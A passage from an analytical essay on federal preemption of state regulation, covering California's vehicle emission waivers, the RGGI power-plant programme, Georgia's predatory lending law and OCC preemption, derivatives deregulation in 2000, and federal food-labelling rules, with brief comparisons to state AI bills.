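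California gave up fairly little. The national programme also cut emissions in states that had never adopted California's standards, and California considered the overall reductions at least as good as those from its own programme.

California made a similar bargain for model years 2017 to 2025. In a July 2011 letter, CARB's chair, Mary Nichols, made the state's acceptance depend on federal agencies adopting standards "substantially as proposed", which meant a projected average of 54.5 miles per gallon across the industry. A board resolution in January 2012 required the final federal rule to preserve at least the greenhouse gas reductions in EPA's proposal. But the state's regulation itself did not make acceptance depend on how strict the federal standard was.

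### The 2018 amendment

In January 2017, shortly before Obama left office, EPA confirmed the federal standards for model years 2022 to 2025. CARB decided to keep accepting compliance with those standards because they would "remain as adopted". In April 2018 the new administration withdrew that confirmation, and in August it proposed to freeze the standards at their 2020 level through model year 2026.

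It was now unclear what California had agreed to accept. The state's regulation referred to the national programme "as adopted by" EPA and codified in a particular part of the federal regulations. Businesses that had invested in cleaner vehicle technology argued these words covered only the programme adopted in 2012. They pointed to Nichols's letter and the board's resolution, and said standards frozen at 2020 levels would no longer be the same programme. CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) agrees with them but acknowledges that some stakeholders thought any later federal version would qualify.

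A court that focused on the regulation and its history could have sided with the carmakers. The provision for model years 2012 to 2016 had specified the date of the federal rules it accepted, but the later one did not. California's staff had also repeated EPA's understanding that the state would accept the federal standards even if the agency amended them after 2012.

If it had, a federal freeze would have weakened California's standard without any decision by the state. CARB estimated that its programme would then lose about half of its greenhouse gas reductions.

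The board voted to amend the regulation on September 28, 2018, five weeks after the federal proposal appeared. The new text accepts the federal rules "as last amended on October 25, 2016". It withdraws the federal option for model years 2021 to 2025 if a later final rule changes the programme, but carmakers could keep using the option until then.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, thought the old wording was clear enough and asked CARB to make any change conditional on a weaker federal standard being final and fully in force. CARB replied that carmakers plan their models years ahead and the twelve other states using its standards also needed time to decide what to do. Global Automakers (2018), a trade association, opposed narrowing the provision "at this time".

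The federal rule that followed in April 2020 was less drastic than a freeze. It required emissions to fall by about 1.5% a year for model years 2021 to 2026, whereas the 2012 standards would have required about 5% a year. Over five model years, those rates would reduce permitted emissions by about 7% and 23%, respectively.

### Fixed and changing references to federal law

California's amendment replaced an ambiguous reference to federal law with a fixed one, which adopts the federal text as it stood on a particular date and is unaffected by later federal amendments. Lawyers often call this static incorporation, as opposed to dynamic incorporation, in which the state rule changes whenever the federal text does.

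When a statute refers to another law without saying whether later changes count, courts have to infer the answer. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the California Supreme Court said that a reference to a specific law normally means that law as it then stood, while a general reference to the law on a subject normally includes later changes. The state statute in that case had incorporated the terms of a treaty with Japan, and the court held that those terms remained part of California law after the United States ended the treaty. A drafter can avoid such litigation by adding a date or the phrase "as amended from time to time".

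A changing reference keeps state and federal rules aligned without repeated state rulemaking, so a technical correction does not force manufacturers to run two compliance systems. If the federal agency raises its standard, the state benefits immediately. But the reference lets the agency lower the state standard too, and a legislature that trusts the agency's current leaders cannot control who will run it later.

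A fixed reference removes that risk, but the state has to update it when the federal rule changes. Read literally, CARB's 2018 text ends the federal option if EPA "alters" the programme, whether by tightening or weakening it. In December 2021 EPA adopted much stricter standards for model years 2023 to 2026. A carmaker that met them would have cut emissions more than under the rollback, but on a literal reading it could no longer use the federal option for the remaining years. If CARB had written "weakened" instead, someone would have had to decide whether a rule with a tighter average but more generous credits was weaker overall.

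A fixed reference is also of little use as the only rule, because firms may have no way to show compliance with the old version once a federal agency stops running the programme. California avoided this problem because carmakers that could not use the federal option had to meet the state's own standards directly.

If California had repealed those standards in 2012, it would have needed a full rulemaking to replace them in 2018, and then a new waiver from an administration that was trying to withdraw the old one.

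### Losing the waiver and getting it back

Good drafting could not protect California from preemption. In September 2019 EPA withdrew the parts of the 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and California's zero-emission vehicle sales requirements. When the federal government weakened its standards in 2020, California's regulation no longer let automakers comply by meeting the federal standards, but the state could not enforce its own.

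Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made their own agreements with California to keep reducing emissions nationwide by about 3.7% a year. They had already invested in cleaner fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing. General Motors, Toyota and other companies instead supported the federal government in court.

EPA restored the waiver in March 2022. The state standards became enforceable again without a new vote in California, much as Louisiana's insolvency law had after Congress repealed the Bankrupt Act. For two and a half years, carmakers had been subject only to the federal standard, which was weaker than California's for much of that time. This was temporary baseline lock-in. There was no coverage gap, because a federal greenhouse gas standard remained in force throughout.

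Fuel producers challenged the restoration because cleaner cars use less of their product. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to sue. The case is back in an appeals court, which has repeatedly paused it while EPA reconsiders its position.

### The 2025 resolutions

The next attack on the waivers went through Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can pass a resolution cancelling a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each chamber, and opponents in the Senate cannot filibuster it. Once the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it.

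In February 2025 EPA sent three of California's waivers to Congress as rules, although it had always said that they were not rules. The most important for carmakers covered Advanced Clean Cars II, California's programme for model years from 2026, which set tighter limits on smog-forming pollution and a rising quota of zero-emission sales. The other two covered trucks.

The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, concluded that the waivers were not rules, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed. Both chambers voted to disapprove the waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025.

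California and ten other states sued the same day. At a hearing on the federal government's motion to dismiss, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that the states' argument was legally untested but that there had been "some irregularity" in Congress's process, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. The case was still pending in September 2026.

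The resolutions raised the question of whether California's earlier rules, which its 2026 rules had replaced, applied again once the state could not enforce the new ones. CARB's *Appendix G* (2025) reports that vehicle manufacturers called the earlier rules "defunct" in a court filing and argued that California would have to amend its law to bring them back. CARB disagreed, but it adopted emergency regulations confirming that the earlier rules applied.

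Those regulations took effect on October 2, 2025. If the manufacturers were right, California went 112 days without enforceable smog standards of its own for the affected new vehicles, though federal ones still applied. The dispute arose because a newer state rule had replaced an older one, which is different from federal law suspending a state rule. A state that expects federal interference could prevent such a dispute by providing, whenever it tightens a rule, that the previous version applies if the new one becomes unenforceable.

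### What binds carmakers in California now

In February 2026 EPA repealed the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. According to *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026), a summary by the compliance company J. J. Keller, the repeal has an effective date of April 20 and reaches back to model year 2012.

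California's own greenhouse gas standards remain. They cover "2017 and subsequent" model years under a 2013 waiver that EPA restored in 2022 and the 2025 resolutions did not affect. Their last step applies to "2025 and subsequent" models, so carmakers must meet the 2025 level, but the standards do not tighten further each year.

| Period | California's greenhouse gas standard | Federal greenhouse gas standard | What applied in California |
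|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 to July 2009 | Adopted, but no waiver | None | No greenhouse gas standard |
| July 2009 to September 2019 | Enforceable | In force from model year 2012 | State standard, which carmakers could meet through the federal one from model year 2012 |
| September 2019 to March 2022 | Not enforceable | In force; weakened in 2020, strengthened in December 2021 | Federal standard, plus voluntary agreements with five carmakers |
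| March 2022 to April 2026 | Enforceable | In force | Both |
| Since April 2026 | Enforceable while its waiver stands | None | State standard |

The last row most clearly shows the danger of tying state law to a federal programme that can change. If California had accepted the programme in whatever form it took, with no end date, carmakers could now argue that they satisfy state law by complying with a federal programme that requires nothing.

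For smog-forming pollution, carmakers may choose between California's older standards and the newer ones that Congress tried to block by resolution. CARB warns that companies certifying only to the older standards do so at their own risk. CARB's *Proposed Second 15-Day Changes to Proposed Title 13 Regulation Order* (2026) would make the newer standards binding on all carmakers again if a court's final ruling held the resolutions invalid, to the extent the ruling allowed. The board approved permanent adoption of the emergency rules in March 2026 but was still revising the wording in July, according to CARB's *Third Notice of Public Availability of Modified Text* (2026).

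Federal limits on smog-forming pollution also remain, because the February repeal covered only greenhouse gases. Federal fuel-economy standards remain too, but in 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing them to zero.

The older state standards are not secure either. WSPA and AFPM, two oil industry associations, argue that California can't keep enforcing them for new model years without an updated waiver or a ruling that an existing waiver covers them. They also accuse CARB of extending the old zero-emission sales requirements beyond the years it wrote them for.

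In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including those from 2009, 2013 and 2022 that allow California's greenhouse gas standards. Reichmuth (2026) explains in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)* that these older standards could become the state's "backstop" against dirtier cars. Reichmuth works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which supports the standards, but the legal point is sound. Without the waivers, neither California nor the states that copy it would have an enforceable greenhouse gas standard for new cars.

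On September 2 Judge Beryl Howell granted California a preliminary injunction against EPA. Each of the four waivers stated that the Congressional Review Act did not apply because the decision was "not a rule". Howell reasoned that EPA had either reclassified the waivers, a step a court could review, or misled Congress about them.

The injunction is an early ruling against the agency, not a final judgment. It does not bind Congress, where members had already introduced resolutions against the waivers. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*, reports that if the administration succeeded, California would be barred "indefinitely" from regulating tailpipe emissions. A later president could not simply grant the same waivers again, because the ban on substantially similar rules would apply.

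California would then have neither a federal greenhouse gas standard nor the power to enforce its own. The Clean Air Act bars state emission standards for new vehicles in general terms, and the bar does not obviously lift when EPA stops regulating a particular gas. States could argue that it does, but the litigation would probably take years.

### A power-plant programme that kept running

In December 2005, seven northeastern states signed the agreement behind the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which limits carbon dioxide from power plants. The states issue a limited number of emission allowances, and power companies must hold one for each ton they emit. Under the agreement, which they signed before the programme started, the states would move into a federal programme only if it was comparable to theirs.

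Unlike an automatic sunset, this required the federal programme to pass a test and the states then to act to end their own rules. But the agreement did not define "comparable" or say who would decide whether a programme qualified. One state could have judged a federal programme by the size of its emissions cuts, and another by whether it let the state keep the revenue from selling allowances.

The states never had to resolve this, because there was never a comparable federal programme in force. In 2009 the House passed a national cap-and-trade bill that would have suspended state caps for several years, but the Senate never passed it. In 2015 EPA adopted the Clean Power Plan, which set carbon limits for existing power plants. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, and it never took effect.

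EPA published the final Clean Power Plan rule in October 2015, and the Supreme Court suspended it less than four months later. If RGGI had contained a clause ending it as soon as a federal agency adopted overlapping requirements, the state programme could have ended that autumn, before its federal replacement was suspended. Under the comparability condition, RGGI continued.

The states have also corrected their own mistakes. RGGI's first caps were far above what power plants emitted, so they required little change. In 2014 the participating states cut the cap from 165 million short tons to 91 million, and in 2025 they agreed on further reductions through 2037. Membership has been less stable, since a programme that survives federal inaction can still lose support in its own states. New Jersey, for example, left and later returned.

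### Why firms turn to the federal government

Carmakers' behaviour since the 1960s fits a theory that DeShazo and Freeman set out in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), an article on climate policy. They argue that state laws change what industry wants from the federal government. A company may prefer no regulation, but once several states have acted, that is no longer an option. The company may then want a single federal rule because it replaces inconsistent requirements and may be weaker than the strictest state rule.

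These two motives can lead to different federal laws. A company that mainly wants uniformity might accept a strict national standard, while one that mainly wants weaker rules will press for preemption even if only one state has regulated. The 2009 agreement, which Freeman helped negotiate as a White House adviser, suited the first kind of company because it gave carmakers one national programme at roughly California's level. The split among carmakers in 2019 suggests that both motives are common and firms weigh them differently depending on what they have already invested.

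The theory also helps explain why federal action may not last. Carmakers got their national programme from EPA because Congress had not passed a climate law. That made the programme quicker to obtain but easier for later administrations to change. EPA weakened the standards in 2020, strengthened them in 2021 and repealed them in 2026.

In *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (2009), the law professor Carlson argues that the most innovative state climate policies came from repeated exchanges between the state and federal governments, rather than from states acting alone. Federal law gave California special authority over car emissions, the state used it to develop new rules, and the federal government adopted the ones that worked. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) similarly built on earlier regional cooperation under the Clean Air Act.

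Older pollution rules are good evidence for this account. The first federal emission standards largely copied California's. In 1988 California required new cars to carry computers that detect faults in their emission controls, and Congress made them mandatory nationwide two years later. In each case California could keep developing its own rules after the federal government adopted similar ones.

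Under the exchange, manufacturers may have to pay to redesign cars for a stricter state standard that the federal government never adopts. Allowing only one alternative standard limits that cost, and the two-year notice period gives manufacturers time to prepare. But the exchange also depends on EPA continuing to grant waivers, which was easier to expect when Carlson wrote, in the year the agency reversed its only full refusal of a waiver.

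## Finance: mortgage lending and derivatives before 2008

Unlike California's vehicle standards, state mortgage laws needed no federal waiver. But in 2003 and 2004, without a new act of Congress, a federal agency exempted national banks from state laws against abusive lending. A clause in Georgia's law then exempted state-chartered banks too, so the law is a real example of a state rule that narrows when federal law preempts part of it. Congress had gone further in the derivatives market in 2000, when it overrode state gambling laws and put very little regulation in their place.

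### Georgia's act and its first retreat

Subprime mortgages are loans to people with weak credit records, usually at higher interest rates. In the 1990s some lenders added terms that could trap borrowers. A prepayment penalty is a fee for paying off the loan early, which makes it expensive to switch to a cheaper loan. With negative amortization, the monthly payments don't cover the interest, so the debt grows. A balloon payment is a large sum due at the end of the loan.

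In 1994 Congress restricted such terms in the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, but only for loans with very high interest or fees. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) reports that these made up about 1% of subprime home loans. The act set a minimum standard, so states could protect borrowers further. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had one in effect.

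Georgia's governor signed the Georgia Fair Lending Act on April 22, 2002, and it took effect that October. CU Times' *OCC Preempts Georgia Predatory Lending Law, Proposes Preemption Clarifying Rule* (2003) describes it as reputedly the toughest in the country. The act limited certain fees on all home loans and restricted repeated refinancing of a middle category of "covered" loans. For "high cost" loans, it banned prepayment penalties, balloon payments and negative amortization, and required lenders to provide counselling first.

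The act also let borrowers sue whoever had bought their loan. Lenders usually bundled subprime loans into securities and sold them to investors, who relied on rating agencies to judge the risk. In January 2003 Standard & Poor's said it would stop rating securities that contained loans covered by the Georgia act, because it could not put a limit on what investors might owe. The other large agencies raised similar objections. Without ratings, lenders would have struggled to sell their Georgia loans.

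The legislature gave in within two months and amended the act on March 7, 2003. The amendment removed the middle category and limited the liability of loan buyers, but kept the restrictions on high-cost loans. The federal government had no part in this change, so the harm from preemption in Georgia has to be measured against the amended act.

### Federal regulators exempt their own banks

American banks can choose a state or a national charter, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises the national banks. National City, a bank with a subprime lending subsidiary called First Franklin, asked the OCC whether the Georgia act applied to it. On July 30, 2003, the OCC ruled in its *Preemption Determination and Order* (2003) that the act did not apply to National City, any other national bank in Georgia, or their subsidiaries.

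A federal rule that took effect on February 12, 2004 displaced state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's lending, including limits on loan terms. A separate regulator had exempted federally chartered savings institutions (thrifts) from such laws in 1996.

Congress had expressly let states set stricter rules than its 1994 lending act, but the OCC relied on older statutes that give national banks their powers to override state rules for those banks. A federal floor in one law therefore did not protect state rules from an agency acting under another. The same could happen with AI if Congress set a floor for safety reports but gave an agency broad powers in a different law.

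The OCC argued that national banks had operated under uniform federal standards since the 1860s. Its *Federal Preemption of State and Local Fair Lending and Mortgage Lending Laws* (2010) cites a 1903 Supreme Court warning about restrictions "as various and as numerous as the States". Bagley, in a note for the New York University Law Review, replied that the state lending laws barely affected national banks' powers and imposed no costs on the national banking system. Bagley wanted courts to check that such preemption orders were at least reasonable, since an agency can issue one far more easily than Congress can pass a law.

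The 2004 rule did replace the preempted state laws with some federal standards. It prohibited national banks from lending mainly on a home's foreclosure value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and from engaging in unfair or deceptive practices. An article published by the Federalist Society argued that these standards resolved the critics' complaint, which would have been legitimate only if the agency had put nothing in place of the state laws.

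National banks still had to follow federal rules, but these were weaker than Georgia's. Georgia had banned particular terms on high-cost loans, while the federal standards set general tests that left more to examiners' judgement. A national bank could charge a prepayment penalty that Georgia prohibited and still argue that the borrower could afford the loan.

### A state law that shrank in step with federal law

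The March 2003 amendment also added a parity provision, which appears in FindLaw's *Georgia Code Title 7. Banking and Finance § 7-6A-12* (2024). It releases state-chartered banks and credit unions from the act "only to the extent" that federal law preempts the act, or "has been determined" to preempt it, for federally chartered institutions of the same type. Independent mortgage brokers remain subject to the act even when a bank funds the loan.

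The provision kept state banks from having to follow stricter rules than competing national banks. Without it, a state bank could have escaped the stricter rules by switching to a national charter, and Georgia would then have lost most of its supervision of that bank as well.

On August 5, 2003, six days after the federal order, the state's banking commissioner ruled that, under the parity provision, the act no longer applied to state-chartered banks and their subsidiaries. The ruling (Sorrell 2003, *Declaratory Ruling*) applied retroactively from March 7, when the provision had taken effect. On this reading, a state bank that made a loan the act prohibited in April 2003 had broken no rule, although neither the bank nor the borrower could have been sure of that at the time.

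Credit unions followed a year later. In July 2002, before the Georgia act took effect, a lawyer at the federal credit union regulator had advised that federal law preempted parts of it. In November 2003, the regulator's lawyers changed their view and said federal law preempted all of it. *Declaratory Ruling* (Sorrell, 2004) released state credit unions in two stages to match those opinions. Letters from the regulator's legal office were enough to end a state duty without a federal rulemaking or a court decision.

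The parity provision is much better drafted than the clause in SB 3444, the Illinois AI bill. Federal preemption for banks did not release brokers or independent mortgage companies, whereas SB 3444 would have ended the whole act for everyone. The Georgia release could also have been reversed without a vote of the legislature. Sorrell warned in both rulings that if the federal decision were overturned or revised, state institutions would again have to follow whatever parts of the act applied to their federal counterparts.

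But the provision created a serious gap in coverage by releasing state banks from the Georgia act without requiring them to follow the federal standards that replaced it. The OCC's 2004 lending standards applied only to national banks. State banks still had to obey general federal law, including the narrow 1994 act, but they were free of both Georgia's restrictions and the federal rule against lending based on a home's foreclosure value. Federal preemption alone would have left them subject to the Georgia act.

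The credit union case shows the same flaw. According to a 2002 letter from the federal regulator's lawyers, federal credit unions could not charge prepayment penalties or interest above 18%. Georgia's provision applied whether or not state credit unions had to obey similar limits. The equivalence clauses in the three state AI acts avoid this problem because they hold developers to the federal standard.

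### What happened to loans after preemption

The 2004 rule changed the law for only some lenders in some states, so researchers could compare several groups. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) studied about 1.1 million 30-year mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. Most were subprime or slightly safer "Alt-A" loans, and lenders had sold all of them to private investors as securities.

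The study counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. It compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, in states with and without strong lending laws. It controlled for credit scores, house prices and unemployment, among other factors.

The clearest effect was on fixed-rate refinancing, where a borrower replaces an existing mortgage with a new one. Before the 2004 rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in other states, but afterwards the gap shrank to 14%. Loans from independent companies also got worse, so some of that change reflected the wider market. After adjusting for this, Ding and colleagues estimated that preemption raised the odds of default by about 20%.

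For adjustable-rate refinancing, the estimated increase was 1.2% for loans made in 2004 and zero for loans made in 2005 and 2006. For home purchases, national banks did about as well as the independent companies or slightly better. The researchers suggest that preemption mattered less for purchase loans because most state laws placed fewer restrictions on them.

*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), the published article, again found that default risk rose more for exempted loans. It described the result as most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report had found almost nothing. Both versions support some increase in risk, but the change makes it unwise to rely on the 20% figure or on the result for any one type of loan.

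The 2010 sample also left out loans paid off or foreclosed on before December 2006, and loans that banks kept instead of selling. The group of national banks changed too, as JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule and national banks bought subprime lenders. Some of the measured change may therefore come from riskier lenders joining the group, although the rule gave them a reason to join.

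Di Maggio and colleagues looked at what lenders offered, using a larger sample of nearly 7 million loans from 2002 to 2005. They compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so that a local housing boom would affect both groups. They treated JPMorgan Chase and HSBC as national banks throughout to keep charter switching from distorting the results.

After the rule, national banks in states with lending laws became about 14 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty. Around 30% of all loans in the sample had one. The average credit score of national banks' borrowers fell by about 41 points relative to other lenders' borrowers. Adding states without such laws as a comparison reduced this fall to about 10 points. It also made the effect on prepayment penalties smaller, though still significant, so the direction of the changes is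 more certain than their size.

The study found that competing lenders that the federal government had not exempted also started to make riskier loans in counties where national banks had a large share of the market. They became about 5 percentage points more likely to offer interest-only mortgages and about 6 percentage points more likely to offer loans that deferred repayment of the debt. They did not add more prepayment penalties, which state law restricted. The complex mortgages they made in these counties were about 5 percentage points more likely to default.

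State law still worked on the loan terms it covered, but competition shifted risk to other terms. This suggests that Ding and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of preemption, since they used independent companies to represent what would have happened without it. The published version, *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), keeps both main findings and adds that competitors used low introductory rates to attract borrowers.

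Neither study shows that preemption caused the financial crisis. Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that the direct effect on national banks explains about 10% of the growth in the loan features they call predatory. The two studies also don't measure whether borrowers as a whole were better off. Several earlier studies cited by Di Maggio and colleagues found fewer subprime loans in states with strong lending laws. Some of the loans that were not made would have harmed borrowers, but others would have helped people buy or keep a home.

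### The regulator's reply

John Dugan, who headed the OCC from 2005 to 2010, denied that preemption had caused the mortgage crisis. In *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010), he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, that the deeper problem was poor underwriting (checking whether a borrower can repay), "especially by unregulated mortgage lenders and brokers".

The OCC supported this with data in *Activities of National Banks Related to Subprime Lending* (2010). It identified the lender behind about 5 million subprime and Alt-A loans from 2005 to 2007 and sorted the loans by the lender's supervisor.

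| Supervisor of the lender | Share of subprime loans | Share of subprime and Alt-A loans |
|---|---|---|
| States only | 63.6% | 57.1% |
| States and a federal agency (state-chartered banks) | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| OCC (national banks and their subsidiaries) | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Federal thrift regulator | 11.5% | 15.9% |

These shares are a strong reason to doubt that the 2004 rule was a main cause of the crisis. Suppose preemption had raised defaults by 20% on every subprime and Alt-A loan that national banks made, which is more than Ding and colleagues found. At a 12.1% share of lending, the extra defaults would have been about 2% of the total. This estimate leaves out the effect on competitors and the earlier exemption for thrifts, but even several times that figure would be a small part of the crisis.

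The data have weaknesses. About 43% of the loans in the database did not name the lender, and the OCC sometimes used confidential information to decide which part of a banking group had made a loan. Critics produced higher estimates. The National Consumer Law Center attributed 31.5% of subprime lending to eight federally supervised institutions. The OCC corrected this figure to 26% but still doubted the source. National banks also lent money to subprime lenders and bought their loans, and counting only the loans that national banks made themselves leaves out this activity.

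The agency also pointed out that its banks' loans performed better. By November 2009, foreclosure had begun on 22% of the subprime and Alt-A loans that national banks had made in those years, compared with 25.7% across the market. This doesn't contradict the two studies, because national banks' loans could be safer than their competitors' and still riskier than they would have been under state law. Ding and colleagues also found that national banks' loans defaulted less often than those of independent companies, both before and after 2004.

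The large share of loans from state-supervised lenders also complicates the case for state regulation, because preserving state power does not guarantee that states will use it well. Nobody had preempted state law for independent mortgage companies, yet many states had no strong lending law, and lenders in states with one still made many bad loans.

Dugan himself favored minimum federal underwriting standards. According to Medill (2010), he told the commission that the crisis would have been "much less severe" if national standards had existed ten years earlier. Congress required lenders to check borrowers' ability to repay in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, but the detailed rule took effect only in January 2014. The act left existing state lending laws in place for independent companies, so they still had to follow those laws in the meantime.

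### Derivatives: state law removed and almost nothing added

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. In a credit default swap, the seller promises to pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. The buyer does not have to own the borrower's debt, so the contract can work as insurance or as a bet.

States had long restricted bets on price movements. In the late nineteenth century, customers of "bucket shops" gambled on share prices without anyone buying a share, and New York outlawed the practice in 1908. Because of such laws, swap dealers later faced the risk that the losing side of a swap would refuse to pay, arguing that the contract was an illegal wager.

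The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on December 21, 2000, removed that risk. It preempted state gambling and bucket-shop laws for the swaps it covered, leaving only general antifraud laws. It also excluded most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from federal commodities regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission could still pursue fraud in swaps based on securities, but it could not require anyone to register or report them.

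This is the clearest case in finance of preemption without replacement, although federal bank supervisors still oversaw the banks that dealt in swaps. No regulator had general authority to make the parties report their trades or set aside collateral against losses.

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the face value of privately traded derivatives grew about sevenfold, from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly exaggerates the money at risk because it counts the sum used to calculate payments. The contracts' market value was much smaller but also rose, from about $3 trillion to $20 trillion.

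The worst losses from swaps were at AIG, an insurance group that had sold protection on about $79 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages. It had not set aside enough money to pay. When the securities lost value in 2008, its customers demanded collateral, and the federal government eventually committed about $180 billion to rescue the company. The commission called the 2000 act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis".

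It is unclear how much of this harm came from losing state law. The law professor Lynn Stout argued that the loss was central, because courts had traditionally refused to enforce purely speculative contracts and the 2000 act made them enforceable. On this view, fewer people would have bought swaps on mortgage securities they did not own if they could not have relied on being paid.

There are good reasons to give state law a smaller role in explaining the crisis. A 1992 federal act had already let regulators exempt many swaps and shielded those swaps from state gambling laws, so the 2000 act extended an existing protection. Interest-rate contracts made up about two-thirds of the market in 2008 and caused few of the losses. A gambling law can void a contract but cannot make a seller hold capital, and the state gambling laws had never contained the rules on collateral and reserves that AIG needed.

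States also had the power to regulate credit default swaps as insurance, but did not use it. The 2000 act did not expressly preempt state insurance law, but that year New York's insurance department advised that a swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss. In September 2008 the state announced that it would regulate some credit default swaps as insurance, then shelved the plan two months later when federal agencies promised to act.

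Most of the harm is therefore better attributed to the lack of federal rules than to the loss of state ones. The loss of state law probably contributed by making speculative swaps legally safer to trade, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

The federal replacement came slowly. In 2010, almost ten years after the preemption, the Dodd-Frank Act required dealers to register, report their trades and put standard swaps through clearing houses, which collect collateral from both sides. Dealers began registering at the end of 2012, and the first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013. Dealers in swaps on a single company's debt did not have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission until November 2021. The act also barred states from regulating swaps as insurance, which New York had considered doing in 2008.

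### A tighter test for bank preemption

Congress responded to the crisis by making it harder for federal banking law to preempt state law. Under Dodd-Frank, federal law generally preempts a state consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. The second test comes from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson*, a 1996 Supreme Court case about a state ban on banks selling insurance.

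The OCC must now judge state laws case by case, support its decisions with substantial evidence, and review each decision at least every five years, which gives some protection against lock-in. The Dodd-Frank Act also rejected field preemption in banking and ended the exemption for national banks' subsidiaries, which had once included First Franklin. Georgia's parity provision exempts only the types of institution that federal law exempts, so this change should also have brought state banks' subsidiaries back under Georgia's lending act.

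The new test settled little in practice. In 2011 the agency dropped the words "obstruct, impair, or condition" from its rule but kept most of its list of preempted state laws. In 2024 the Supreme Court considered the test in *Cantero v. Bank of America*. The bank had paid no interest on escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' advance payments for property taxes and insurance, although New York requires banks to pay at least 2%.

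A federal appeals court had ruled for the bank because the New York law was meant to control how the bank used its powers. In May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, since almost any state banking law would fail such a test. It told lower courts to judge how far each state law interferes with a bank's powers by comparing it with the laws in the Court's earlier cases. The justices did not decide whether federal law overrode the New York law.

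Two federal appeals courts ruled in 2025 that similar state laws could apply to national banks, but on May 5, 2026, the court that had heard the New York case ruled for Bank of America again.

In August 2025 the Justice Department and the National Economic Council, looking for state laws to displace, asked the public to identify those that harmed the national economy. Banking groups named the escrow laws, and the OCC proposed to preempt them that December. The OCC's final *Preemption Determination* (2026) covers New York's law and thirteen others, including those of Guam and the US Virgin Islands. It took effect on June 18, according to KPMG's *OCC Final Actions Related to Escrow Accounts and Charges* (2026).

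The agency paired the determination with a second rule confirming that banks may decide whether to pay interest on escrow accounts. It argues that state laws requiring interest directly conflict with that freedom. If courts accept this argument, an agency could avoid much of the 2010 test by first writing a rule that gives banks a choice and then preempting any state law that limits it.

The agency also says it does not have to show that the state laws cost banks money, and that it relied on no technical studies or data. Critics doubt that this meets the requirement for substantial evidence. CSBS, which represents state bank supervisors, objected that the proposals would help national banks "at the direct expense of consumers and competition".

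Supporters say that borrowers pay for the interest in other ways. One told the agency that after Iowa repealed its interest requirement, lenders' fees for new mortgages fell substantially compared with those in similar states. That may be right, but it depends on banks passing on their savings, which the federal rules do not require. The determination removes a state duty to pay interest without replacing it with a federal one. If a state's escrow law had a parity provision like Georgia's, the determination would also release the state's own banks from the duty.

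## Food labels: years between displaced state rules and working federal ones

Georgia released its state banks retroactively, so the gap there is hard to date. The gaps for food labels are easier to date because statutes and regulations set almost all the dates. Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically engineered food lost its legal force 65 months before federal labels became mandatory. California had no enforceable requirement to post calories on menus for at least 76 months, and the state's own legislature caused much of that gap.

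### Three dates for each duty

A coverage gap runs from the date the state duty ended to the date firms first had to comply with the federal law. The date the federal law passed is easy to mistake for either of these, but it does not determine the gap's length.

### Vermont's four weeks

Vermont's law took effect on July 1, 2016. Makers of packaged food produced wholly or partly with genetic engineering had to say so on the package or risk a penalty of up to $1,000 a day for each product. On July 29, President Obama signed the U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016), which ended the state requirement four weeks after it began.

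The act contains two bars on state law. The National Law Review's *President Obama Signs S. 764 Law Preempting Vermont GE Labeling Law* explains that one applies only to foods under the federal standard and forbids state rules that are "not identical" to it. The other forbids any state requirement to label food or seed as genetically engineered. Both took effect immediately. In principle a state could copy the federal standard, but that standard did not exist until almost two and a half years later.

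Congress had given the Department of Agriculture two years to write a disclosure rule. The department published its final rule in December 2018, about five months late, and disclosure became fully mandatory on January 1, 2022, according to *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, a 2025 decision on the rule by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit.

### What the federal label left out

Refining can remove nearly all the genetic material from foods such as beet sugar. Vermont's law still covered these foods because it depended on how a food was produced. The federal act covers food that "contains" modified genetic material, and the department decided that a food contained none if tests could not detect it. Once a company had shown that its refining process left nothing detectable, it did not have to test each batch.

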